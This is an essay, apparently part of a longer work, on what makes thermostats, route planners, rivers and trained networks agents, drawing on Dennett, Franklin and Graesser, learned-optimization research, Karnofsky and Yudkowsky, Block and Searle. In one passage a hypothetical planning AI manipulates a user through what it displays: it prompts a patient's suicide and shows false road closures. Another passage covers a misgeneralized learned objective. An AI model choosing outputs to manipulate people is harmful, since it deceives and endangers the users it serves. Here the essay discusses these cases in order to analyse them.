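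The thermostat registers the temperature at its sensor, which can differ from the temperature of the room. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes agents that value states of the environment from agents that value their own observations, and notes that many toy agents could be described either way. Both descriptions fit when each state of the environment produces its own distinct observation, because the agent then gets the right observation exactly when it gets the right state. If a candle burns under the sensor, the thermostat leaves the heater off even though the room is cold, so "it wants a reading of 20" predicts its behavior better than "it wants the room at 20 degrees." Whether the reading matches the room depends on where the installer put the sensor, and so on the house as well as the device.

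The blanket also has almost no closed loop, even when the control is in the right place. The control senses the bedroom's temperature, but a blanket hardly warms a bedroom, so the control's output has almost no effect on what it senses later. The manufacturer still found it natural to say that the control "thinks."

Perhaps the loop matters more for desires than for beliefs. A heating controller might read the temperature only once a day, at 6:00 in the morning, and work out how long the heater must run to bring the room to 20 degrees. By the next reading, the room has cooled completely. One morning the controller reads 18 degrees. The heater warms the room by a tenth of a degree a minute, so the controller runs it for twenty minutes. At 6:10, with the room at 19 degrees, someone opens a window and the room begins to warm only half as fast. The heater goes off at 6:20 with the room at 19.5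 degrees. An ordinary thermostat would have kept it on until about 6:40, when the room reached 20.5 degrees.

The once-a-day controller has live input, and it senses the same room it heats. We can say that at six o'clock it believed the room was at 18 degrees. But it is hard to say that it still wants 20 degrees at half past six, when the room is cooling and it does nothing. The ordinary thermostat keeps responding to the difference between the room's temperature and the setting, so it is natural to say that it continues to want 20 degrees.

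### Acting on what one senses later

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) made the closed loop part of the definition of an agent, to distinguish what programmers had begun to call software agents from ordinary programs. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had defined an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that every program meets this definition if we count whatever supplies its input and receives its output as its environment. The thermostat web page would then be an agent whose environment was its visitor.

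Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and so as to affect what it will sense in the future. They add that no one else has to feed it input or interpret and use its output. The agenda can come from evolution or a designer, so it can be the agent's own even if the agent didn't invent it.

The thermostat passes this test. Franklin and Graesser put it at the low end of the range, with one or two senses, a single action and an "absurdly simple control structure." They accept this result, though they sound a little embarrassed by it and remark that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes of a definition.

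A payroll program is not an agent on this view. It takes in information from the world and puts out payments, but those payments would not normally affect what it takes in later. It also runs once and then does nothing until someone calls it again. The phone planner and the thermostat web page are ruled out for the same reasons. A spell checker that runs when a writer asks for it is typically not an agent either, but one that watched him type and corrected his mistakes as he went along might be. Both could use the same dictionary and rules, so the difference lies in how they are connected to the world, as in the thermostat web page argument.

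It follows that whether something is an agent depends on where it is. Franklin and Graesser say that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in an environment without light. By the same reasoning, a thermostat becomes an agent when somebody unpacks it and connects it to a heater. This sounds odd if we think of agency as a property of the machine alone, but less odd if "agent" is like "bridge," which describes a plank only when it lies across a stream.

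The definition does not require the environment to be physical. One example is Sumpy, a program that moves through a computer's file system, compressing files and making backup copies. The definition also covers artificial creatures that exist only in a computer's memory. By contrast, an earlier definition by the computer scientist José Brustoloni requires agents to act in the real world and so excludes software. If Sumpy is an agent, the program that controls the simulated heater presumably is too.

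The chess computer only displays its moves, and often a person has to move the pieces. But in chess, announcing a move usually counts as making it, and the move changes the position the computer has to respond to next. Displaying a route on the phone planner, by contrast, does not move the car. So a program that only displays its output can still be an agent if the display itself changes the situation it has to respond to.

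Some route planners come closer to passing the test. Many track the car by satellite, run for the whole journey, and find a new route when the driver misses a turn. Drivers often say that such a planner "wants" them to turn around, as we would expect if the view were right. These planners still need a driver to act on what they display, although one could count the driver as part of the loop.

Franklin and Graesser treat planning as a property that some agents have and others lack, like learning or the ability to move between computers, so they do not think an agent has to search. They report Brustoloni's classification, which divides agents into regulation, planning and adaptive agents. A regulation agent, such as a thermostat, reacts to each input as it comes in and "always knows what to do." Franklin and Graesser admit that their definition must fail in borderline cases, because everyday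 concepts are fuzzy, and that the class it defines is probably too large to be useful without further divisions.

### Dennett's richer thermostat

Dennett thinks a thermostat's closed loop is too simple to give it beliefs about anything in particular. He first grants it half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler, but takes this back almost immediately because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most, he says, it can believe that something is too much one way or another and that doing a certain thing will change it. With letters replacing the specifics, it can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F, it should do K.

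What a thermostat's internal state stands for depends on the wiring, because the same mechanism could regulate a water tank or a train. Dennett argues that the thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler because the thermostat is attached to that boiler and there is no other boiler the belief could be about. This gives the internal state a meaning of a sort, but anyone could change that meaning by rewiring the thermostat.

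He then imagines improving the thermostat bit by bit. It gets an eye that can recognize people huddled together and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. It gets some knowledge of geography, so it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel for the boiler, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping.

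Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything else. A mechanism that only compares a number with two thresholds could also run a water tank, unlike one that reasons about Winnipeg, shivering and fuel dealers. As we add senses and actions, fewer interpretations of the internal states fit everything the device does. Eventually only one is left in practice, though never in principle, and we can't imagine another setting in which the device would work. At that point we say it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

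Dennett describes this as a two-way constraint between the device and its environment. If we hold such a device in one state, it works properly only in a very specific environment. If we let its state vary and move it somewhere new, its sensors detect the change and put it into a state that suits the new place.

Each of our two machines has about half of this. We can move a thermostat to another house and it will respond to the temperature there, but being in the "on" state tells us almost nothing about where it must be. A route planner with a map of every road in France is in a state that fits only one country. If we take it to Japan, though, it will continue to display routes from Paris to Lyon as if nothing had happened. (The planner with five roads lacks even this specificity, since the same five numbers could be freight prices.)

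Dennett's example supports the view only in part. In it, what a machine's states are about depends on how the machine is connected to the world. But a single sensor and a single switch are a poor connection, and the improvements he imagines all require more internal complexity. A general-purpose eye is no use to a device that can only compare two numbers. If the connection has to be this rich, it can't explain the thermostat's apparent agency, because a device that computes so little can't be well connected.

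A defender of this view can reply that Dennett is describing what it takes to have definite beliefs about heat, which is more than it takes to seem like an agent. People who say that the thermostat "thinks the room is too cold" don't usually check whether it could also run a train. They see it on the wall of a particular room, so they take the thought to be about that room. It is harder for them to tell what the phone planner's thoughts would be about, because they can't see anything that connects it to the roads.

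### An adviser who only speaks

Some machines that only display their outputs do seem to want things. McCarthy remarks in his notes that when a program wants more paper in the printer, it beeps and displays a message. The program can't fetch the paper itself. He answers the complaint that "it wants more paper" is just a long-winded way of saying that the printer is out of paper by pointing out that the program can want paper while the printer still has some. It may ask early because it expects a long print job or because the competent operator is about to go off duty, or it may mistakenly believe that it is almost out.

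In these notes he suggests that saying a program wants something has to give us information about how this occasion or this program differs from others. Such a description is most useful when the program has several ways of getting what it wants and we can't say which it will use. The thermostat web page meets this standard poorly because it has only one way of responding, which we already know. The printer program meets it better. It is also part of a closed loop, because the operator who hears the beep brings paper that the program can then detect.

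A person can get even less feedback from the world than the phone planner does and still plainly be an agent. Imagine a woman who advises drivers by mail. They write to tell her where they are, where they want to go and what they have heard about the roads. She writes back with a route and never learns whether they took it. Like the phone planner, she depends on other people to supply all her information and use her answers.

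If an illness left her able only to listen to letters and dictate answers, nobody would conclude that she had stopped being an agent, even if nurses kept her so comfortable that she never had to ask for anything. This suggests that her agency doesn't depend on the closed loops in the rest of her life, such as getting up when she is cold or making tea when she is thirsty.

A better reply is that her words do more than the planner's display. She can warn a reckless driver, try to persuade him, or ask him to write back about the state of the river. If he writes back, her output has changed her later input. She also chooses what to write based on what she expects him to do when he reads it. But her agency does not seem to depend on getting an answer, since she would still have been trying to help if the post office had lost every letter she sent.

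The adviser does much better on matched ontologies than on the closed loop. If a letter mentions three days of heavy rain, she can work out that the low road may be under water, even though the driver said nothing about a flood. She can reason about anything he can put in a letter, and discuss any of it in her answer. The planner can use rain only if somebody has converted it into a closed road or a longer travel time. So perhaps a system can make up for a missing loop by understanding enough about the world its outputs concern.

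The most convincing reply is to return to the view's original, weaker claim that a good enough connection to the world lets even very simple computation produce behavior that suits the intentional stance. This claim allows that something could be an agent for other reasons. The adviser's reasoning, for example, is so rich that we need the stance to predict what she will write, whether or not she ever finds out what happens next.

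This reply keeps the adviser from being a counterexample, but the view then explains less about the phone planner. The adviser has no connection to the roads either, so the lack of connection can't be the whole reason the planner seems like a tool. We have to add that the planner's search is not rich enough to make up for that lack, and we can't tell from the view how rich a search would have to be.

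### A river

A river presents the opposite problem, because it is connected to the world but doesn't seem to be an agent. The slope of the ground determines where the water goes, and the water wears away the ground, which changes where it goes later. If a landslide blocks a valley, the water rises until it spills over the lowest point in the barrier and begins to cut a new channel. Unlike the route planner, the river can get around an obstacle that nobody has marked on a map. People sometimes say that a river wants to reach the sea, much as Dennett's electrician said that lightning wants to reach the ground, but few would seriously call it an agent.

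A defender of the intentional stance who excludes rivers because the stance adds nothing to our predictions about them will find it hard to keep counting thermostats as agents. Anyone who knows that water runs downhill and fills hollows can already predict the lake behind the landslide, and anyone who knows the thermostat's two thresholds can predict its behavior just as easily.

It is more promising to say that a river has no input, computation and output to match the four maps. We could still try to apply them. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* assumes a boundary between agent and environment without specifying where it lies, so we could draw it around the water and call the slope an observation and the flow an action. But these would be names for parts of a single process, since the slope makes the water move without any intermediate state that registers the slope. Someone can disconnect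 a thermostat's sensor from the heater and wire it to an alarm instead, but nobody can detach a river's response to a slope and connect it to something else.

This separation between registering and acting also allows the thermostat to be wrong when there is a candle under the sensor, and the blanket control to be wrong on the window sill. We might say that a river took a wrong turn if it ends in a desert basin, but no part of it had registered a route to the sea that didn't exist.

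If the defender excludes the river in this way, though, connection to the world is no longer enough to make something seem like an agent. The system must also have some internal state that affects what it does and can misrepresent the world. A thermostat has barely any such state, only a reading and the position of a switch, whereas the route planner has a whole map that can be wrong.

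## The view that internal search makes an agent

Unlike a river or a thermostat, the route planner also uses its map to work out several routes from A to D and compares them before it displays one. If internal search makes an agent, the planner is much more of an agent than the thermostat, and people who talk more readily about what the thermostat wants have ranked the two machines in the wrong order.

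The case for this view is clearest when something goes wrong. If the heater breaks down, the thermostat can still only operate its switch. If any one of the five roads is closed on the planner's map, the planner can still display a route to D. If two roads are closed, it can do so for seven of the ten possible pairs, and for the other three no route remains.

Search also gives a clear sense in which the planner has a reason for its output. It displays A–C–B–D because the other two routes take longer. Someone could edit the travel times without changing how the program ranks routes, or have it compare tolls instead of minutes without changing which roads are open. The planner's "beliefs" and "wants" are therefore separate parts of the program, and the search combines them. A thermostat also has a separate reading and setting, but it doesn't use them to predict what would happen if the heater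 stayed off.

### Optimizers and bottle caps

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function that the system itself explicitly represents. An objective function is a rule for scoring alternatives, such as the planner's rule that fewer minutes are better.

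On this view, planning algorithms in general are optimizers, so the route planner qualifies. The thermostat explicitly represents its target of 20 degrees but doesn't qualify, because it never scores one possibility against another. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, regardless of how its behavior looks from outside.

If optimizing requires internal search, a bottle cap isn't an optimizer. It keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did the searching, among possible tools for the job. The example comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), and Filan credits it to Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher.

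Filan was arguing against definitions based only on results. Under such a definition, a system optimizes something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system were missing or acted randomly. An open bottle eventually loses its water, so the cap would count as optimizing the amount of water in the bottle. Filan admits that this counterexample isn't very compelling, since someone could exclude the cap because it is easier to describe as a rigid object. So he adds his own liver, which is hard to describe as anything simple. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, and his bank balance would be much lower, but it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

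Filan later noticed, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, that these definitions can also exclude things that are optimizers. We can make up a similar case in which a spare thermostat stands ready to take over whenever the usual one fails. The room would be just as warm without the usual thermostat, so judged by results it contributes nothing, even though it is the one controlling the temperature.

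Filan thinks a better definition should refer to what happens inside a system. Ideally, we could apply it by reading a program's source code, because one reason for wanting a definition is to identify dangerous optimizers without running them. He also rejects a definition close to Dennett's, on which an optimizer is something we can usefully predict only by assuming that it pursues an objective. This definition fails when we have the source code, because we can then compute the program's behavior mechanically, without assuming an objective. In a later review of his post, he described agency as "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system," but added that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet produced the definition he wanted.

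But the bottle cap and the liver don't show that an optimizer must search. One reader of Filan's post suggested that an optimizer only has to sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and connect the sensing to the acting so that some objective tends to increase. A thermostat easily passes this test. The bottle cap fails because it senses nothing. The liver senses the blood but not the bank balance, so it doesn't count as an optimizer of the bank balance.

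### Selection and control

Demski had supplied the bottle cap example, but he thought the definition of an optimizer left out too much. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argued that people use the word "optimizer" for two different things. A selection process can try any of the possibilities open to it and get a score for each. Only its final choice matters, so considering a bad option does no harm beyond the time it takes. A control process gets one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which follows a single path through the air, and every turn it makes affects what it can do next.

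The phone planner is a selection process because it can calculate that A–C–D takes 10 minutes and reject that route before anybody has driven anywhere. The thermostat is a control process. If it leaves the heater off too long, the room gets cold, and it can't try that hour again.

A control process can also contain a search, so Demski's term is broader than "controller" as used here. A chess program cannot take back a move in a real game, but it searches through many possible moves before making each one. The driving planner imagined earlier also contains a search, although its car can take only one road at a time.

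Demski describes a series of cases between the bottle cap and the chess program. A thermostat corrects a reading that is off. He compares plants to very complex thermostats that achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings with no apparent target stored inside them. A guided missile may keep a simple model of where its target is, but it probably steers by a formula rather than by comparing paths. Only the chess program meets the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Demski agrees that a controller with a powerful search inside it clearly seems like an agent, and that nobody knows a better way to build a very powerful controller. But he thinks things start to seem like agents before that point, and his plant example is a good reason to agree.

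We can use Demski's distinction to judge the route planner in two ways. As a selection process, it does as well as possible when it displays the 8-minute route, because no other route on its map is faster. As a control process, we judge it by what happens on the road, and after the flood the driver never reaches D. Demski compares this to the difference between a map and the territory it represents, and the route planner has an actual map.

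Selection and control are also hard to distinguish. A search is partly a control process, because it has to choose which possibility to look at next and can't recover the computing time used on a poor choice. The route planner chooses by a fixed rule. It takes the nearest unexplored place, without working out what would happen if it explored another place first. The planner's search therefore includes steps not much more sophisticated than a thermostat's. Demski admits that he is still somewhat confused, and suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system.

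### The dispute over Google Maps

Google Maps would be an agent if search were enough to make one. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used it as his main example of a program that is not an agent. The example came from his critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. A reader reposted that part of the critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

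As Karnofsky understands it, Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The user can follow that route, ignore it, or change the settings and ask again. He calls such a program a tool. A tool and an agent may both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the available data. The tool then summarizes this calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thinks that no instruction tells the tool to maximize anything, so it is a category error to say that the tool wants something, and we have no reason to expect it to trick us.

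He thought practically all software worked this way or could easily be set to, and that much more intelligent programs could too. As long as programmers can separate calculation from execution, they can leave out the execution. He expected the result to be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He preferred to call Karnofsky's imagined system a "planning Oracle," and did not argue that Google Maps was an agent. He objected that such an oracle sounds simple only until someone tries to specify it mathematically. An oracle and an agent would both need a model of the world and a way of finding good plans, so they would be much more alike on the inside than on the outside.

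Even route planning is harder than it sounds, because a program can't check every route. Yudkowsky says he would start with a standard method called A* search. It resembles the method described earlier, but it also estimates the remaining time from each place, so the program explores the promising places first. If this were too slow, he would give the estimates extra weight. That would speed up the search, but the program might miss the best route.

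This can happen even on the four-place map. Suppose the program estimates that D is 2 minutes from B and 5 minutes from C, both too low, and counts the estimates double. B then scores 4 + 2 × 2 = 8, and C scores 2 + 2 × 5 = 12. The program explores B first and reaches D in 9 minutes. Because 9 is less than C's score of 12, it stops and displays A–B–D, although the 8-minute route is on its map. So we can no longer predict exactly what the planner will do from a desire to display the fastest route. Its output also depends on which answers its search finds easily, and Yudkowsky expects the same of any system that has to solve much harder problems.

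Yudkowsky also worries about how the program reports its answer. If we asked the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommended a move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible sequences. We could require plans that users can understand, but the program would then have to model the user and choose its explanation by the effect it would have on her. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a reader in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program only displays a message saying that he will certainly die soon, because it predicts that he will then kill himself and the disease will be gone at no cost.

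This program is dangerous because it searches among things it could say, whereas the route planner searches among routes the driver could take. Suppose she never follows a route with more than two roads. The ordinary planner displays A–C–B–D whether or not she will follow it. A planner that compared possible displays by how soon she would arrive might instead show A–B–D, or display a false message that the road from C to B was closed. Karnofsky is right that the ordinary planner has no reason to trick anyone, and Yudkowsky is right that this wouldn't be true of every program that only displays its answers.

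A phone's route planner poses a serious problem for the view that search makes an agent, because however long it searches, it never evaluates anything it could do itself. If search does make a system an agent, it probably has to be a search among the system's own possible actions.

### What search would explain

Even someone who prefers Dennett's account may need search to explain why the intentional stance works. Rohin Shah accepts that the stance captures what people mean by agency, but he objects that it can't support arguments about the risks of advanced AI. In those arguments, a system typically does something new and catastrophic once it is out in the world, because it is an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" only means that we can reliably predict the system from the intentional stance, we still have to ask why we can, and why the predictions should hold up in situations unlike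 any we have seen.

Suppose a route planner has answered a hundred requests and displayed the fastest open route every time, but nobody has ever closed the road from B to D. If the program only stores answers to the usual requests, we can't tell what it will display when that road closes, but if it searches a map, we can expect it to display A–C–D, 10 minutes.

A defender of Dennett can reply that "reliably" should include new situations, so a system that stops making sense in them was never an intentional system. This is reasonable, but we then need a reason to think the pattern will continue. For Bennett's food-seeking animal, the reason was evolution or learning, and search would be another. Shah also mentions other details of how a system works, extrapolation from observed trends, and the kinds of solution that training tends to produce.

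Even if we are certain that a program is searching, we can still mispredict where it will go, because we also need to know how it scores its plans. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that has learned to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might be looking for doors or for anything red, and its behavior so far would be the same. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it could go to a door or to a red object.

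"Risks from Learned Optimization" also argues that we can find an objective for anything if we ignore its internal workings. A bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but saying so is as uninformative as saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is. According to the paper, the objectives of real optimizers are likely to be more informative, because an optimizer selects its outputs to score well. But the paper calls this an assumption, and says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

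### A table with every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) argues that good behavior can come from the wrong kind of process. The paper discusses the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep all those in which one side's contributions are sensible.

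When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one and types the next line. When she replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It will answer sensibly whatever she types, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster," since any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

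He compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Once we know this, we stop giving Jones credit for the moves.

Block's machine goes through a list, but it doesn't search in the sense used here, because it never compares two replies to see which is better. His example therefore gives the search view some support. If he is right, two systems could have exactly the same capacities for behavior even though only one is intelligent. But he does not say that intelligence requires search. He allows that Martians could think by very different processes from ours and still be intelligent. He says his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which perhaps has to do with general principles of learning and problem solving.

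A similar machine for the four-place map would look up its answers in the 32-line list described earlier. The search view gives a reason to call the planner an agent that doesn't apply to the lookup machine, even though both display the same routes.

A common reply to Block is that his table could never exist. The list for our small map also grows much faster if it has to cover changes in travel time as well as closures. If each of the five roads may be closed or take any whole number of minutes from 1 to 60, the list needs 61^5 lines, about 845 million, which would fit on a phone. With 40 roads, it needs more than 10^71 lines, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

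The computer scientist Drew McDermott estimated the size of Block's table in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). McDermott calculates that a judge who can type 500 characters has about 7.3 × 10^988 possible messages, most of them gibberish. Limiting her to the 10,000 most common words, with a small allowance for new words and punctuation, leaves about 3.3 × 10^367. For comparison, the volume of the observable universe is about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any particle. For a conversation of about 50 exchanges, rather than a single message, McDermott puts the table at roughly 10^17,500 entries, though multiplying his own figures gives an even larger number.

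Block was aware of the problem. In a passage that McDermott quotes, he suggests that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, in which case the whole table could fit into a space the size of a human head. This is a fair answer if the question is what intelligence is, since a definition should hold for possible machines as well as actual ones. But it doesn't help us understand what is going on inside a real system. When a real program gives good answers across a huge range of situations, we can be sure it isn't looking up complete conversations.

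McDermott also thinks that the table might be intelligent. Someone could build it by automatically computing in advance what a program that models a human mind would say to everything, rather than having a team of writers imagine every conversation. McDermott regards the resulting table as an optimized version of the program, and argues that we should grant it any mental states that we would grant the program.

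We could produce the 32-line list by running the planner's search once for each set of open roads. By McDermott's reasoning, we would then have as much reason to attribute beliefs and desires to the list as to the planner. The bottle cap example suggests the opposite, because the list only stores the results of the planner's search. This second view seems better, since the planner can take a changed travel time into account and the list cannot.

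The article *Behaviorism and psychologism* disagrees with Block on other grounds. It accepts that his machine isn't intelligent, but argues that we can tell this from its use of language rather than from its internal processes. Block concedes that the machine can't talk knowledgeably about events after its programmers finished the list, but replies that a castaway on a desert island would be just as ignorant of recent events and no less intelligent.

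### Strong play without looking ahead

A program can also do well without a complete table or an explicit search. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, normally explored many possible continuations before each move. One of its parts, the policy network, gave each possible move a probability directly from the current position. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues had this network play without any search, and it won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a Go program that did search.

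In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 10 million chess games, with evaluations of the positions from Stockfish, a chess program that searches deeply. Their network did not look ahead, but it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

These networks are hard to fit into the search view. An opponent will usually be right to assume that such a program wants to win and will take an undefended queen. The networks can't be relying on complete tables either, since there are far too many positions to store. They are more like a driver who has lived in a town for years and takes the best road without considering the others. We wouldn't say that she becomes less of an agent as she learns her way around.

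A defender of the search view could answer that the search took place earlier, when Stockfish evaluated the positions and the training procedure searched among possible settings for the network. But if an earlier search by something else is enough, the bottle cap also counts as an agent, because a designer searched among possible designs before making it.

A better response is that the chess program may in fact search. In its strongest version, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. It never considers how the opponent might reply, but it does compare alternatives. In a position with 30 legal moves, it compares ten times as many alternatives as there are routes from A to D on the planner's map. The program lacks search only in the sense that it doesn't look ahead, and the definition of an optimizer doesn't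 clearly require looking ahead.

### Search inside a trained network

A network may also have learned to look ahead by itself. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull them, so a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish, which makes Sokoban a common test of planning. The network learned by trial and error, and its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a procedure for searching.

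Bush and colleagues first looked for ideas that a planner would need. They used probes, which are simple programs that test whether a network's internal activity reveals a particular fact, such as which way a box will later leave a certain square. They then studied how plans formed inside the network.

A plan that researchers can read might still have no effect on what the network does. Bush and colleagues tested for this by intervening on the plans inside the network, and confirmed that the plans affected its behavior. The plans also appeared at the same stage of training as an ability to do better with extra computing time, which Block's machine would lack. We would expect this if the network was using the time to plan.

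The network had learned a procedure that strongly resembled bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two paths meet. On the four-place map, this search could go forward from A to C and backward from D to B, then find the one-minute road between C and B. The network seemed to carry out many such steps in parallel. This comes from a qualitative analysis of one type of network in one game, so we can't infer from it whether AlphaGo's policy network or the chess network did anything similar.

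The people who built a program can't always tell us whether it searches. Reading the source code, as Filan hoped to do, may not help much either. The code of a trained network is mostly instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, so we would have to look for any search in the combined effect of those calculations. On the search view, we couldn't call the Sokoban program an agent until someone had found a search there. Yet someone who saw the program walk around a box to push it from the other side would already say that it wanted the box on the marked square.

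## The view that neither machine is an agent

People invented the Sokoban rule that boxes belong on marked squares, and other people rewarded the network for getting boxes there. In the same way, someone in the house chose 20 degrees for the thermostat, and a programmer chose to have the route planner rank routes by minutes. Some philosophers conclude that neither machine is an agent, because each has only a derived purpose, meaning one it has only because a maker or user gave it.

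If someone turns the thermostat down from 20 to 15 on a winter evening, it lets the room cool and does nothing to keep the old setting. If a programmer changed the route planner's code to display the slowest route, it would do that just as dependably. On this view, when we talk about what either machine wants, we mean what some person wants from it.

The word "only" in the definition matters. A farmer may breed and train a dog to herd sheep, but the dog also wants food and company, whatever the farmer intended.

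### Purpose as feedback

The best-known argument that machines can have purposes is in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of wartime work on an anti-aircraft aiming device that had to predict where a plane would be when the shell reached it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues classify things by how they behave and deliberately ignore their internal structure. Behavior is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behavior is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. Some purposeful behavior involves negative feedback, in which the gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next.

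"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" holds that only some machines are purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands don't move toward any particular final state. Someone can use a gun to hit a target, but can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because reaching the target is part of how it works.

The paper does not mention thermostats, but the thermostat clearly belongs with the torpedo, since the gap between the room's temperature and the setting controls the heater. The phone planner is more like the gun. A driver can use it to get to D, but her progress does not affect what the program does. So this account ranks the thermostat above the planner, as people do in ordinary talk, and does not count the planner's search in its favor.

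The account depends heavily on the words "may be interpreted," which its defenders admitted were vague. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) objected that their definitions were too broad, since, for example, a motionless object surrounded by moving ones would count as behaving. He also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps the temperature moving between 19.5 and 20.5, so we could also say that its goal is to keep the temperature moving, or to switch the heater off as often as possible. We say the goal is a room at 20 degrees at least partly because we know why people heat their houses.

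One of Taylor's examples was a compass needle, which swings back to north whenever someone pushes it aside. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, conceded that it seemed desirable to call the needle's movement purposeful. This weakened their case, because hardly anyone thinks that a compass needle is trying to do something. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, similarly contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which has a goal, with a pendulum returning to rest, which doesn't.

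In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, von Glasersfeld (1990) points out that the magnetic field alone determines where a compass needle comes to rest. A feedback device compares what it senses with an internal reference, so the same input can lead to different behavior. At 18 degrees, a thermostat turns the heater on if its dial is set to 20 but leaves it off if the dial is set to 15. The setting is a physical part of the device, so an engineer could find it without asking what anyone wanted.

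This is a good answer to the charge that observers read the goal into the thermostat, but it doesn't show that the goal is the thermostat's own. Von Glasersfeld says the user of such a device always sets its goal. He borrows a distinction from the cybernetician Gordon Pask between the purpose people have for a machine and the purpose in it. Somebody designs a cigarette lighter to light cigarettes, and the finished lighter has that purpose in it. Archaeologists who dug it up could work out what it did without knowing anything about its maker. So a purpose can be in a machine and still be derived.

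Taylor set a stricter condition, that something behaves purposively only if it desires a result and believes that its behavior will bring that result about. The belief can be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), Perry similarly held that an action is purposive if its agreement with the agent's expectation determines it, and he already used the thermostat as an example. Both accounts make purpose depend on belief, and Dennett would grant the thermostat a few beliefs. Taylor's objection therefore needs a further argument that such beliefs aren't real.

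### Searle's room and the robot reply

Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains and Programs* that running a program is never enough, by itself, to make anything in a machine be about something. He imagines being locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, and the book tells him which Chinese symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same rules as a program would only be doing what he does, so he concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

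Searle also attacks McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. He says a real belief can be strong or weak, nervous or dogmatic, and he sees no sign that a piece of metal on a wall has anything like that. He thinks the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. But McCarthy and Dennett don't accept that starting point, and the Chinese room argument gives them no reason to, because it is about programs and a thermostat made from a metal strip and a contact doesn't run one.

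He also says that our tools extend our purposes, so we naturally describe them as if the purposes were theirs. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why people talk this way less readily about the phone planner, which is just as much a tool.

The robot reply matters most here. Its defenders say that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese because nothing connects his symbols to the things they stand for. They would therefore put the program in a robot with a camera and motors, so that it can see and move around. Searle first remarks that this gives up the idea that thinking is only manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Without his knowledge, some symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he passes out move the robot's arms and legs. He follows the same rules and understands no more than before.

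The same argument applies to the thermostat web page. A man in a room receives slips of paper with three numbers on them, and a rule book tells him whether to pass out a 1 or a 0. At first, the numbers come from a visitor to the page. Later, someone connects the room to a temperature sensor and a heater without telling him. His answers now keep a house near 20 degrees, but his work hasn't changed, and he doesn't know that it has anything to do with heat.

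This view contradicts the connection view if the connection view is about which machines really are agents. Searle could agree that the wired page *seems* more like an agent than the unwired one, and that we can predict more from the intentional stance once the page is wired up. But he would deny that the wiring gives it any beliefs or desires.

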